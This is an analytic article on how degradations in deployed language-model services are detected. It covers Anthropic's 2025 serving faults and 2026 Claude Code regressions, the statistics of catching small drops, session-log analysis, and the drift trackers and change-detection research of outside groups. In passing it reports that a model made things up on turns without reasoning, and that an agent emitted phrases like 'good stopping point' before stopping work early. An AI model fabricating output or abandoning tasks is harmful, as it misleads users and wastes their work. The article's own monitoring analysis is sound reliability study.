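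In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a different fault. The software used an approximate search to find the most likely tokens quickly, and this search was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. For some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), it returned completely wrong results.

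Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 90%. If the search fails to return that token, the software has to choose a different one, so the output is wrong even though the model calculated the probabilities correctly.

Whether this fault appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran just before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which had become fast enough to use, and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

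### Why the usual checks found nothing

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, spot checks by engineers, and canaries, which are small releases that expose a change to a few users first. The benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding benchmark typically records whether the finished program works. If a corrupted token causes a syntax error, the model can read the error message and correct the line, and the benchmark still counts a success even though a user would have waited longer and perhaps paid more.

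Spot checks are poor at detecting faults that appear irregularly and differ between platforms, because a small trial includes too few affected requests. Suppose a trial covers 1,000 requests, of which 60% normally succeed, and a fault affects 0.8% of them and halves their success rate. The fault then affects eight requests and turns two or three successes into failures, but chance alone typically moves the number of successes by about 15.

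The load-balancing change of 29 August did not alter the models, so nobody had much reason to suspect it. Complaints rose sharply the same day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

### How a small fault disappears in an average

Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were. If a team assumes that the success rate on affected requests fell from 60% to 30%, it can use the formula for case counts in the first section to calculate how many graded answers it would need before and after the change to detect that drop with 80% power at the 5% level.

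| Requests compared | Success before and after | Graded cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| All, with 0.18% affected | 60% to 59.95% | about 13 million |
| All, with 0.8% affected | 60% to 59.76% | about 650,000 |
| All, with 16% affected | 60% to 55.2% | about 1,660 |
| Affected server pool only | 60% to 30% | about 40 |

If a fault affects a share f of requests, the average falls by f times the drop on the affected requests, so a fault that affects a tenth as many requests takes about 100 times as many cases to detect. The share was 16% only in the worst hour, and a team would have had to grade 1,660 answers from that hour to detect the fall within it.

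The last row assumes that the team compares short requests on the wrong servers with short requests on the right ones. Engineers who don't yet know where the fault lies have to test every pool and use a stricter threshold. With 100 server pools and a total false alarm allowance of 5%, each pool needs about 93 cases instead of 40. The total is about 9,300 cases in each window, still far fewer than 650,000.

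A milder fault is much harder to find. If success on misrouted requests fell only from 60% to 55%, a team would need about 1,500 cases to detect the drop if it measured only the pool, or 23.5 million if it measured the overall average.

Engineers can fill the slices with test questions whose answers they know. Sending 40 short questions directly to the long-context servers would show that short requests do badly there, but not that users' requests were ending up on those servers. If the engineers sent the questions through the public entry point instead, only 0.8% would reach the wrong servers. They therefore need test results for each server pool and a log of which pool receives each request.

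### Traces that engineers could not open

Reading an answer is the quickest way to spot a fault such as a Thai word in English text, but Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. Anthropic acknowledges that these limits kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

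Conversations that users submit are only a partial substitute. Engineers can use them to reproduce a fault but not to estimate how often it occurs, because people report bad answers more readily than good ones.

Finding the three faults requires different levels of access to users' text. A log of request lengths and server pools would be enough to find misrouted requests, without any text. Software can count unexpected characters in the output and report only the total. Anthropic has added a test for such characters to its release process. The compiler fault is harder to find because the wrong token may be an ordinary word, but engineers can detect it by running the same calculation on two kinds of hardware, using their own prompts. For example, Anthropic's test case for the faulty search gave correct results on ordinary processors.

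### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code combines a model on Anthropic's servers with a program that runs the session. The program assembles each request from standing instructions, settings and the conversation so far, then carries out the model's tool calls, such as reading or editing a file. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes at the program level caused the complaints of spring 2026 and also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

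On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. At high effort, some requests took so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the decision.

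Anthropic's tests had detected this loss. They had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort, and the company judged the trade worthwhile. Many users disagreed. A better evaluation would not have settled whether the trade was worthwhile without a limit on how much quality the company could acceptably give up for speed.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with every request, so that the model can see why it made previous edits. The servers cache recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, but they discard the cache after a period of inactivity. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour.

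The program went on deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning for that task disappeared. The model repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also meant that requests no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

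The third change came on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7, that tended to write at length. It added a line to the standing instructions that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and the final answer to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing the instructions line by line, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the limit on 20 April.

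A drop of that size is difficult to detect. If the score fell from 80% to 77%, a comparison of two independent samples would need about 2,900 questions for each version. If both versions answered the same questions, and 6% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, about 780 questions would be enough. Anthropic does not report how many questions or evaluations it used. With many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance, though the same result for two models makes that less likely.

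None of the repairs changed the model. The engineers restored a setting, corrected a program and deleted an instruction. Developers who called the same models through the API, without Claude Code, did not have the problem. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) also concludes that the models were not the cause, but it relies on Anthropic's account. Users had less evidence about the cause, since anyone whose results got worse on 16 April had received a new model and a new instruction that day.

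### What staff and automated tests did not reproduce

Anthropic's employees use Claude Code every day, but many were using a version for testing new features instead of the public one. According to InfoQ (2026), this is one reason internal use revealed none of the three problems. Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion bug harder to find. One affected how the company's servers queued messages for staff. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and unintentionally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested a public version.

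The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as unit tests and end-to-end tests. It was triggered when a session sat idle for an hour, which never happens in an automated test that runs straight through. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Afterwards, engineers had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. But the engineers already knew the code had a bug, so the result does not show how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on thousands of changes without bugs, or whether anyone would have noticed the one correct warning among them.

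### What a coding agent's trace records

Users of a coding agent can read all of their own traces, which gives them an advantage over the provider's engineers. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, save a log of every session by default. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected such logs from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026 for *TraceLab*. Their first release covers 4,265 sessions, with 357,161 model calls and 432,510 tool calls. SyFI, the group behind the dataset, has since expanded it to 8,058 sessions from 52 people.

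The raw log of a session contains:

- the model, the permission settings and the session's title
- the user's messages
- the model's reasoning, in encrypted form
- the text shown to the user
- each tool call with its exact inputs, and the result

Every event has a timestamp, and every model call has a token count. Codex also reports how many of those tokens were used for reasoning, but Claude Code does not. A Claude Code user can see that the model produced 800 tokens, for example, but can't directly see how many were for reasoning.

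Before publishing, Zhu and colleagues removed the messages, tool inputs and tool results. They kept the length of each text, the tool names, the token counts and the times, and replaced user and project identities with codes. The remaining data resemble what a provider could monitor without reading anyone's work.

Even these reduced traces would have helped detect the deletion bug. The median pause before a user's next message was 1.4 minutes, the 90th percentile was 20.6 minutes and the 99th was 13.9 hours, so between 1% and 10% of pauses lasted more than an hour. A provider could compare the sessions that contained such a pause with the rest. It could also check how much of Claude's input came from the cache. That share was normally about 98% when Claude continued after a tool result, and it should have dropped in sessions with the bug.

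### Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's public issue tracker. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she and a collaborator, Ben Vanik, had been running dozens of Claude Code sessions at once to write compilers and other low-level software. The analysis behind the complaint covers 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April.

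Claude itself analysed Vanik's data and wrote the report, as Vanik noted when posting a copy under the title *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The main measure was how many files the model read for each file it edited. A programmer who changes code without reading the code around it is more likely to break something.

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
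|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6% | 24% | 34% |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible self-corrections, per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

The traces show that behaviour changed in these sessions. The first two measures come from recorded actions, so they don't require anyone to judge the quality of an answer. The interruptions suggest that users noticed a difference at the time. The first measure needs only tool names, so anyone with the reduced TraceLab records could calculate it, but the second also needs file names.

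The size of the change is less certain because the first period, used as the reference, is short and unstable. Vanik's January logs were mostly lost. Based on the report's percentages, the first period contained about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the third. Reads per edit were already falling during the first period, from 21.8 in its opening days to 6.3 in the first week of February and 5.2 in the second. A different starting date could make the decline look much larger or smaller.

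The work had changed as well. In February, one to three sessions ran at a time on two parts of one project. In early March, five to ten or more ran at a time across ten projects. Some kinds of work need less reading than others, and the report does not give reads per edit for each project.

A ratio of two reads per edit does not by itself indicate a fault. In the first TraceLab release, 22.8% of Claude's tool calls read a file and 13.0% edited one, which is about 1.8 reads per edit. The developers in that release were doing different work, mostly with a later model. The ratio is informative only when compared with the same team's earlier sessions on similar tasks.

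Some of the report's other figures are weaker. A script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to the problem, so it may not have been running earlier. The report's breakdowns also don't add up to 173. The counts by type total 149, and those by date total 176.

The report also describes an 80-fold rise in model requests between February and March, and attributes part of it to wasted work. But it counts 5,608 user prompts in February and only 1,498 model requests. Almost every prompt leads to at least one request, so the February request count must be incomplete and the rise is exaggerated.

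Analysing such logs is safer when ordinary code calculates the figures. In *Claude Code EAP Report*, shcv used code for most of the numbers drawn from one user's 518 sessions, and used a language model mainly to sort the tasks and draft the text. That analysis made 529 statistical comparisons, enough to produce about 26 false positives at the 5% level.

### The disputed cause

Laurenzo attributed this to the model reasoning less. The logs did not always show the reasoning, so the analysis estimated its length from the length of a signature attached to each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month, and to 600 after 12 March.

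The report also attributed the loss of quality to a change that hid the reasoning from users. Anthropic introduced the change gradually between 5 and 12 March, and someone independently reported a loss of quality on 8 March, the day the share of reasoning that was hidden passed one half. But reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, so a change in March cannot have caused that fall.

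Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied under the name bcherny that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He named two other changes that would have affected the length of the reasoning. When Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason, a mode called adaptive thinking. On 3 March (4 March in the later postmortem), Claude Code switched to medium effort. Cherny presented both changes as carefully tested improvements for most users and explained how to turn them off.

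Laurenzo answered that no combination of effort settings had removed the problem in earlier tests. VibeCodeHQ reports that Cherny then acknowledged a fault in adaptive thinking, saying the model had made things up on turns where it did no reasoning. Asked whether other internal changes could have caused the decline, Cherny said there were none. Anthropic had introduced the deletion bug on 26 March, a week before Laurenzo filed the complaint, but had not yet traced it.

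In mid-April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that the company was still giving the change in default effort as its explanation and denied that it was saving computing power. The fuller account followed on 23 April. Fortune (2026) reported that users had felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

The postmortem confirmed that Claude Code had got worse, but it explains little of Laurenzo's main result. All three causes date from 4 March or later, after most of the fall in reads per edit. The deletion bug overlapped with only the last week of the logs, and the length limit came after they ended. Adaptive thinking fits the dates better, but the postmortem does not mention it, and reads per edit had dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 before adaptive thinking became the default. The change in projects may account for some of the rest of the fall.

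Session logs cannot separate these explanations, because the model, the settings and the work all changed within a few weeks. Engineers could separate them with an experiment in which they take stored tasks, restore the code as it stood at the start of each, and run each task several times with adaptive thinking on and off and with effort at high and medium. If reads per edit fell only when adaptive thinking was on, that would suggest adaptive thinking was the cause. In the report, Laurenzo also asked Anthropic to include the number of reasoning tokens in its responses, which would let users measure the length of the reasoning instead of estimating it.

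### The promises of 2025 and the failures of 2026

After the first incident, Anthropic promised better evaluations, more monitoring of live systems and faster investigation. The second incident tested all three.

| Promised after the 2025 faults | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations that better distinguish working from broken systems | The length limit passed several weeks of testing |
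| Continuous evaluation on live servers | The API worked normally, while Claude Code did not |
| Faster tools for investigating users' reports | Finding the deletion bug took more than a week |

The first set of promises dealt with infrastructure. Tests that send questions straight to the API would have passed throughout March and April 2026, because they bypass the program that deleted the reasoning. A monitor has to use the product as customers do, with the same settings, standing instructions and long pauses. In both incidents, Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

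The 2026 remedies address the causes more directly. Anthropic committed to having more employees use the exact public version and to running a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever the standing instructions change. It also committed to a waiting period and gradual release for changes that might reduce quality. The evaluations directly address the length limit. Employees using the public version might still have missed the deletion bug, because the display change hid it in most sessions there too.

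Releasing a change gradually limits how many people a fault can harm, but it also makes the fault harder to see in an average across all users. To detect it, Anthropic would have to compare users who have received the change with those who have not.

OpenAI had already tried the same remedy with its own staff when it investigated complaints about Codex in autumn 2025. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes moving all employees, for the length of the investigation, to the setup that outside customers use. The company also ran extra evaluations across its combinations of servers and hardware, and released a new feedback command.

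### Later incidents

These measures did not stop such faults at OpenAI. On 15 May 2026, the head of Codex acknowledged that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours, according to Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. OpenAI said the next day that it had fixed the bugs.

A month later, Vaughan (2026), in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem*, advised Codex users to name the model and reasoning effort in their settings, and to choose a dated version where one exists. This protects against an unannounced change of model or default. It would have helped with Claude Code's effort setting, but not with the deletion bug, which came with a new version of the program, or with the faults of August 2025, when servers ran the model users had asked for badly.

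Public notices can be hard to interpret because providers use the same words for different problems. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI posted a status-page notice titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). Eight minutes later, the notice listed three affected API services but did not specify whether requests were failing or answers were getting worse.

Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (27 November 2026) concerned requests that returned errors. Engineers deployed a fix six minutes after the notice's first update. Software can count failed requests as they occur, but the misrouted requests of August 2025 all returned an answer, and Anthropic took a month to correct the routing.

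## Outside tests of language models: how small a change can be detected

Customers can also test a model themselves. Marginlab, a company with no ties to the makers of frontier models, runs the newest release of Claude Code every day on about 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, and publishes the share solved. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults prompted the project.

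*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* points out that the tests run in the ordinary command-line program, with no extra software around it. A test of the API alone would have missed the faults of spring 2026.

In late January 2026, the tracker reported a statistically significant decline. Claude Code had solved 54% of tasks over the past month, in 655 runs, compared with a baseline of 58%. A member of the Claude Code team replied that a fault had entered the program on 26 January and that the team had rolled it back on 28 January. The numbers support the alert only weakly, although the reply seemed to confirm it.

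### Testing the January alert

If Claude Code solves 58% of tasks on average, its score on 50 independent tasks has a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42/50), or about 7 percentage points. If its performance hasn't changed, its score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the average, or about 14 points either way, on about 95% of days. A score of 50% on one day is well within this range. Even a real fall of 14 points would produce a score outside the range only about half the time. The fall would have to be about 20 points to have an 80% chance of being detected on a single day.

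Longer windows make smaller changes detectable. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the tracker's later thresholds as 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The last two look slightly too low. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a threshold of 13.8 points for 50 runs implies 5.2 for 350 and 2.6 for 1,400 at the same success rate.

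For the 655 runs in January, the margin is 3.8 points, so the four-point fall is barely statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04. This calculation treats the baseline success rate of 58% as exact, but Marginlab must have estimated it from a limited number of runs. If the baseline came from another 655 runs, a fall would have to reach about 5.4 points to be significant, and a four-point fall would have a p-value of 0.14. The baseline would need about 6,500 runs, or 130 days of testing at 50 a day, before a four-point fall became significant. Marginlab also checks daily, weekly and monthly figures, which makes a false alarm more likely.

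The fault doesn't easily explain the drop either. A drop of four points over 655 runs means about 26 fewer solved tasks. If the fault affected two days, or 100 runs, it would have had to cut the success rate on those days from 58% to about 32%. If it affected three days, the rate would have had to fall to about 41%. Either figure is low enough to set off the daily alarm. A milder fault that cut the rate by ten points for two days would have lowered the monthly score by only 1.5 points, and the rest of the decline would need another explanation, possibly chance. Anthropic's reply did not say how much the fault affected success rates.

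More runs a day would make smaller changes detectable, but would cost more. A co-author of SWE-bench, an older benchmark of the same kind, suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five runs of each task would make 1,500 a day, which would reduce the daily margin of error to about 2.5 percentage points if the runs were independent. Marginlab, which uses a $200 monthly subscription, estimated that 50 runs would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, so 1,500 would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day. Daily tests of this size would still miss some faults, such as Claude Code's deletion bug, which appeared only after an hour's pause.

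### Counting only the tasks whose result changed

The calculations so far treat each score as if it came from a fresh set of tasks. If the old and new versions attempt the same tasks, a tracker can compare them task by task, which removes most of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. For this comparison, *When LLMs get significantly worse* adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

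Suppose a team gives 1,000 tasks to both versions of a model.

| | New version solves it | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version solves it | 570 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 386 |

The success rate falls from 60% to 58.4%. The test ignores the 956 tasks on which both versions had the same result, because they don't favour either version. The other 44 results flipped. If the versions are equally good, each flip is as likely to be a new failure as a new pass, so the number of new failures behaves like the number of heads in 44 coin tosses. The probability of 30 or more is

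p = [C(44, 30) + C(44, 31) + … + C(44, 44)]/2⁴⁴ = 0.011

where C(44, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 44 flips. The test is one-sided, since the team only wants to know whether the model got worse.

An unpaired comparison of 60% with 58.4% has a standard error of 2.2 points. The 1.6-point fall is therefore 0.73 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.23. To reach a p-value of 0.011 without pairing, the team would need about 9,800 tasks for each version.

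If a share f of results flips, and neither version is better, the difference between the two scores has a variance of f/n. In an unpaired comparison the variance is 2pq/n, where p is the success rate and q is 1 − p. In the example, f is 4.4% and 2pq is 48%, so the variance is about 11 times as large without pairing. Pairing helps less as more results flip at random. If 108 tasks newly failed and 92 newly passed, the score would fall by the same 1.6 points, but the p-value would be about 0.14.

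Variation between runs limits how much pairing can help a tracker with 50 tasks. Five new failures and no new passes would be significant (p = 0.03), so in the best case the tracker could detect a fall of ten points in a day. But a coding agent may solve a task one day and fail it the next without any change in the software. With ten new failures and five new passes, the score also falls by ten points, but the fall is not significant (p = 0.15).

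If the old and new versions of a model each gave the same answers on every run, running the benchmark ten times would multiply both kinds of flip by ten and make the p-value tiny without adding any information. *When LLMs get significantly worse* therefore averages the results for each task over all its runs, then uses a permutation test that randomly swaps the old and new averages for individual tasks. If Marginlab's 50 tasks are the same each day, a month of runs would become 50 pairs of averages. These could show that Claude Code had got worse at those tasks, but how far the result applied to programming in general would depend on how well the 50 tasks represent it.

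### The smallest fall detected

The researchers tried their tests on open models that engineers had altered to run more efficiently, mostly by storing numbers with fewer bits. They used six benchmarks totaling 25,282 questions, but only five of them for the largest model, Llama-3.3 70B.

The smallest fall in accuracy that the paper highlights is 0.29 percentage points, which occurred when Llama-3.3 70B stored its cache of intermediate results in 8-bit numbers. Of 20,282 questions, 453 went from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right (p = 0.025). By the paper's formula for power, a repeat of the experiment would detect a true fall of this size only about 64% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 32,000 questions.

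The result also depends on whether the threshold accounts for the number of tests. The researchers ran three tests on each version. One pooled all the questions, one looked for the worst benchmark, and one combined the benchmarks' p-values. They flagged a version if any test gave a p-value below 5%. This rule alone guarantees only that the false alarm rate is below 15%, although the rate was lower in simulations. To guarantee 5%, the threshold for each test would have to be 1.7%, and the 0.29-point fall would not be flagged.

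Whether a fall in performance can be detected depends on where it occurs as well as on its size. One 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B lost only 0.11 points overall, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 17 answers changed from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. Two of the three statistical tests gave p-values of about 1.3%.

The tests also showed a 4-bit version of the 70B model scoring 18% instead of 57%. The loss was much smaller when the researchers spot-checked the same model in a different serving program, which suggested a bug in the program they had used.

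A team can save money by leaving out questions that rarely flip. Llama-3.1 8B was run ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, to find the ones whose results varied. A reduced set of 6,807 questions kept 89% of the flips caused by the 8-bit cache and 86% of those caused by a 4-bit version. But the missing flips were on questions that had looked stable. A new kind of fault could break many of those, and a monitor that had dropped all the easy questions wouldn't detect the failures.

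### Reading the probabilities behind one word

Other methods test only whether the model has changed, without scoring its answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Along with the token, some services return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers contain far more information than the token alone.

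Suppose a change to the model lowers the probability of its most likely reply from 60% to 57%. By the formula for case counts, someone who could see only the replies would need about 4,200 from each period to detect this. Someone who could see the log probabilities would immediately see the value for that reply fall from −0.51 to −0.56. This value also fluctuates a little when the model hasn't changed, partly because a server processes requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the rounding, so the method needs several readings, but not thousands.

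It works as follows:

1. Collect the same number of readings from each period, such as ten.
2. For each token, average its log probability within each period. If a token is missing from a reading, use the lowest value in that reading.
3. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore the sign, and average these differences over all the tokens.
4. Use a permutation test, which shuffles the readings between the periods, to check whether the result is unusually high.

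In the example, if the probability of the second most likely token rises from 30% to 33% and that of a third token stays at 10%, the differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0, and the statistic is about 0.05.

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a collection of slightly altered models. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each. They trained some variants for an extra 1 to 512 steps, using one conversation per step. They made others by deleting some of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or adding random noise to them.

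The table compares the method with two alternatives. AUROC here is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. The cost is for one round of requests an hour at OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token texts from 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

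The log probabilities' advantage over the algebra questions is mainly their lower cost, since the margins of error for the two AUROCs overlap. The difference in detection was larger for small changes. The log probabilities reliably revealed the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra scores did so only when one in 16 was deleted, and the text comparison only when half were. Low-rank fine-tuning, a kind of training that uses fewer computing resources and changes the weights much less, was hard to detect with any of the methods.

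The low price covers only one reading an hour, so a window of ten readings takes ten hours to fill. The test also requires a service that reveals log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, 23% of 710 responding endpoints (each a model served by a particular provider) revealed them. Access can also disappear or become more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which raises the price of each reading.

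### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 readings with the next, and flagged a change when the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A difference of 1.0 in log probability means a token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. These thresholds are much stricter than those in the laboratory tests, so the live monitor would have missed many of the changes in TinyChange.

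It still found 37 suspected changes, at 29 endpoints. The rate was 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies serve. The monitor flagged nothing at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Nobody confirmed any of the 37 alarms. The researchers wrote to some of the providers about the earlier ones. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Without confirmation, the researchers could not calculate how many of the alarms were false or how many changes they had missed.

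### Prompts on the border between two answers

For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", prompts for which two replies are almost exactly tied.

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's replies are. If one token's raw score is higher than another's by Δ, the first is exp(Δ/T) times as likely as the second, where T is the temperature. When the scores are tied, Δ is 0 and both tokens are equally likely at any temperature. If a small change to the model then raises one score by 0.01, the effect depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, which is practically undetectable. At a temperature of 0.001, the favoured token becomes exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as the other, and the model gives the same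 reply almost every time.

Chauvin and colleagues prove that almost any small change becomes easier to detect as the temperature approaches zero, if at least two tokens are tied for most likely. If one token is more likely than all the others, detection becomes nearly impossible because the model gives the same reply before and after the change. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers round numbers, and fluctuations between requests can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

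To find border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts, three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that get more than one distinct reply. They record 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a reference. To check for a change, they send each prompt three more times and measure how much the new replies differ from the reference.

Several prompts are necessary because three replies to one prompt can easily match by chance. If two replies are equally likely, all three will be the same a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed. The probability of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. After a real change, most of the five prompts would typically produce three identical replies.

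On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method had an AUROC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year. The text comparison, also run at temperature zero, had an AUROC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Where a service provides log probabilities, using them is still cheaper and slightly more accurate.

The researchers found border inputs for 78% of the 131 live endpoints they searched. They had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January 2026. Two more may be related to a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model.

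A change counted as lasting only if it followed at least four days of stability and then held for at least four days. This rule filters out noise, but it would also miss a fault like the one in Claude Code in January, which lasted two days.

### Changed, but not necessarily worse

Together AI's customers received a newer model with twice as many parameters. Many may have got better answers, while others may have had software that relied on quirks of the old model and stopped working. Replies to a one-token prompt change in the same way in both cases, so a tester could not distinguish the two however many replies they collected.

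Neither method can measure whether replies have got better or worse, because there is no correct reply to the letter "x". The log-probability statistic also discards the direction of each difference. Even a superficial change can trigger an alarm. One of the 37 suspected changes, at an endpoint run by Chutes, was probably a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts text into tokens and back. The tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same.

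In the paired results of *When LLMs get significantly worse*, the sum of new failures and new passes measures how much the results changed, and the difference between them indicates whether the model got worse.

| Version compared with the original | New failures | New passes | Results that flipped | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, same command run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 points |
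| Llama-3.1 8B, 8-bit model (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 points |
| Llama-3.3 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | −0.29 points |

Results flipped almost equally often for the two 8-bit versions of the smaller model, but only the version with the 8-bit cache got worse. The 70B model's results flipped less than half as often as those of the 8-bit model in the second row, yet the 70B model lost accuracy and that 8-bit model did not. An alarm that goes off when more than 5% of results flip would therefore have missed the 70B model's loss of accuracy and flagged the 8-bit model unnecessarily. Even running an unchanged model on different hardware or with different serving software flipped up to 2.8% of results.

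The absence of an alarm is equally hard to interpret. Both change-detection methods examine only the start of a reply, so a provider could make answers shorter without affecting the test. They also do not cover programs such as Claude Code, where the January fault was. The routing fault of August 2025 affected 0.8% of requests at first. A monitor that sends 24 requests a day would hit a fault of that size about once in five days, and a single odd reading barely changes the average.

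*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recommends using the cheap test to decide when to run an expensive one. At Marginlab's estimate of $2 to $3 a task, a paired test with 1,000 tasks would cost $2,000 to $3,000, while running 50 tasks every day at API prices would cost at least $36,500 a year. If an endpoint changes about once a year, a team could run the larger test after each alarm for less than a tenth of the cost of daily testing. The team would have to record the old version's result on every task beforehand, because customers may not be able to run a model after the provider replaces it.

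## An AI interviewer: when the graders change as well as the system

The trackers in the last section could score a programming task by running the finished code, but someone has to watch the recording of a job interview and grade it. A change in the average grade can therefore come from the system or from the grader. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a deployed AI interviewer over five months in which both the system and the graders changed.

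The agent, called Zara, interviews job applicants by voice and video for micro1, a company that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. Company records imply that Zara conducts between 32,000 and 91,000 interviews a week. From late March to late August 2026, three reviewers graded 2,611 recordings, well under 1% of the total, in 14 batches about two weeks apart.

The grading form had nine parts, including conversation structure, latency (how long the agent takes to reply), freezes and audio quality. Each part had a checklist, and the stability index was the average share of items passed across the nine parts. Reviewers also rated their overall impression from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session.

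Reviewer A graded every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and graded roughly half of each batch. Reviewer C graded only 47 recordings, all in the 21 May batch.

### Separating the grader from the agent

Zhang and Esposito treat each score as a sum:

score = θₜ + γᵣ + noise

Here θₜ is the agent's quality in batch t, and γᵣ is the severity of reviewer r, which is negative for a strict reviewer. Two reviewers who grade the same batch are grading the same agent, so the average difference between their scores estimates their difference in severity. When one reviewer grades two batches, the change in their scores estimates how much the agent changed. If A had left on the day B arrived, it would have been impossible to tell from the scores whether B was stricter than A or the agent had become worse.

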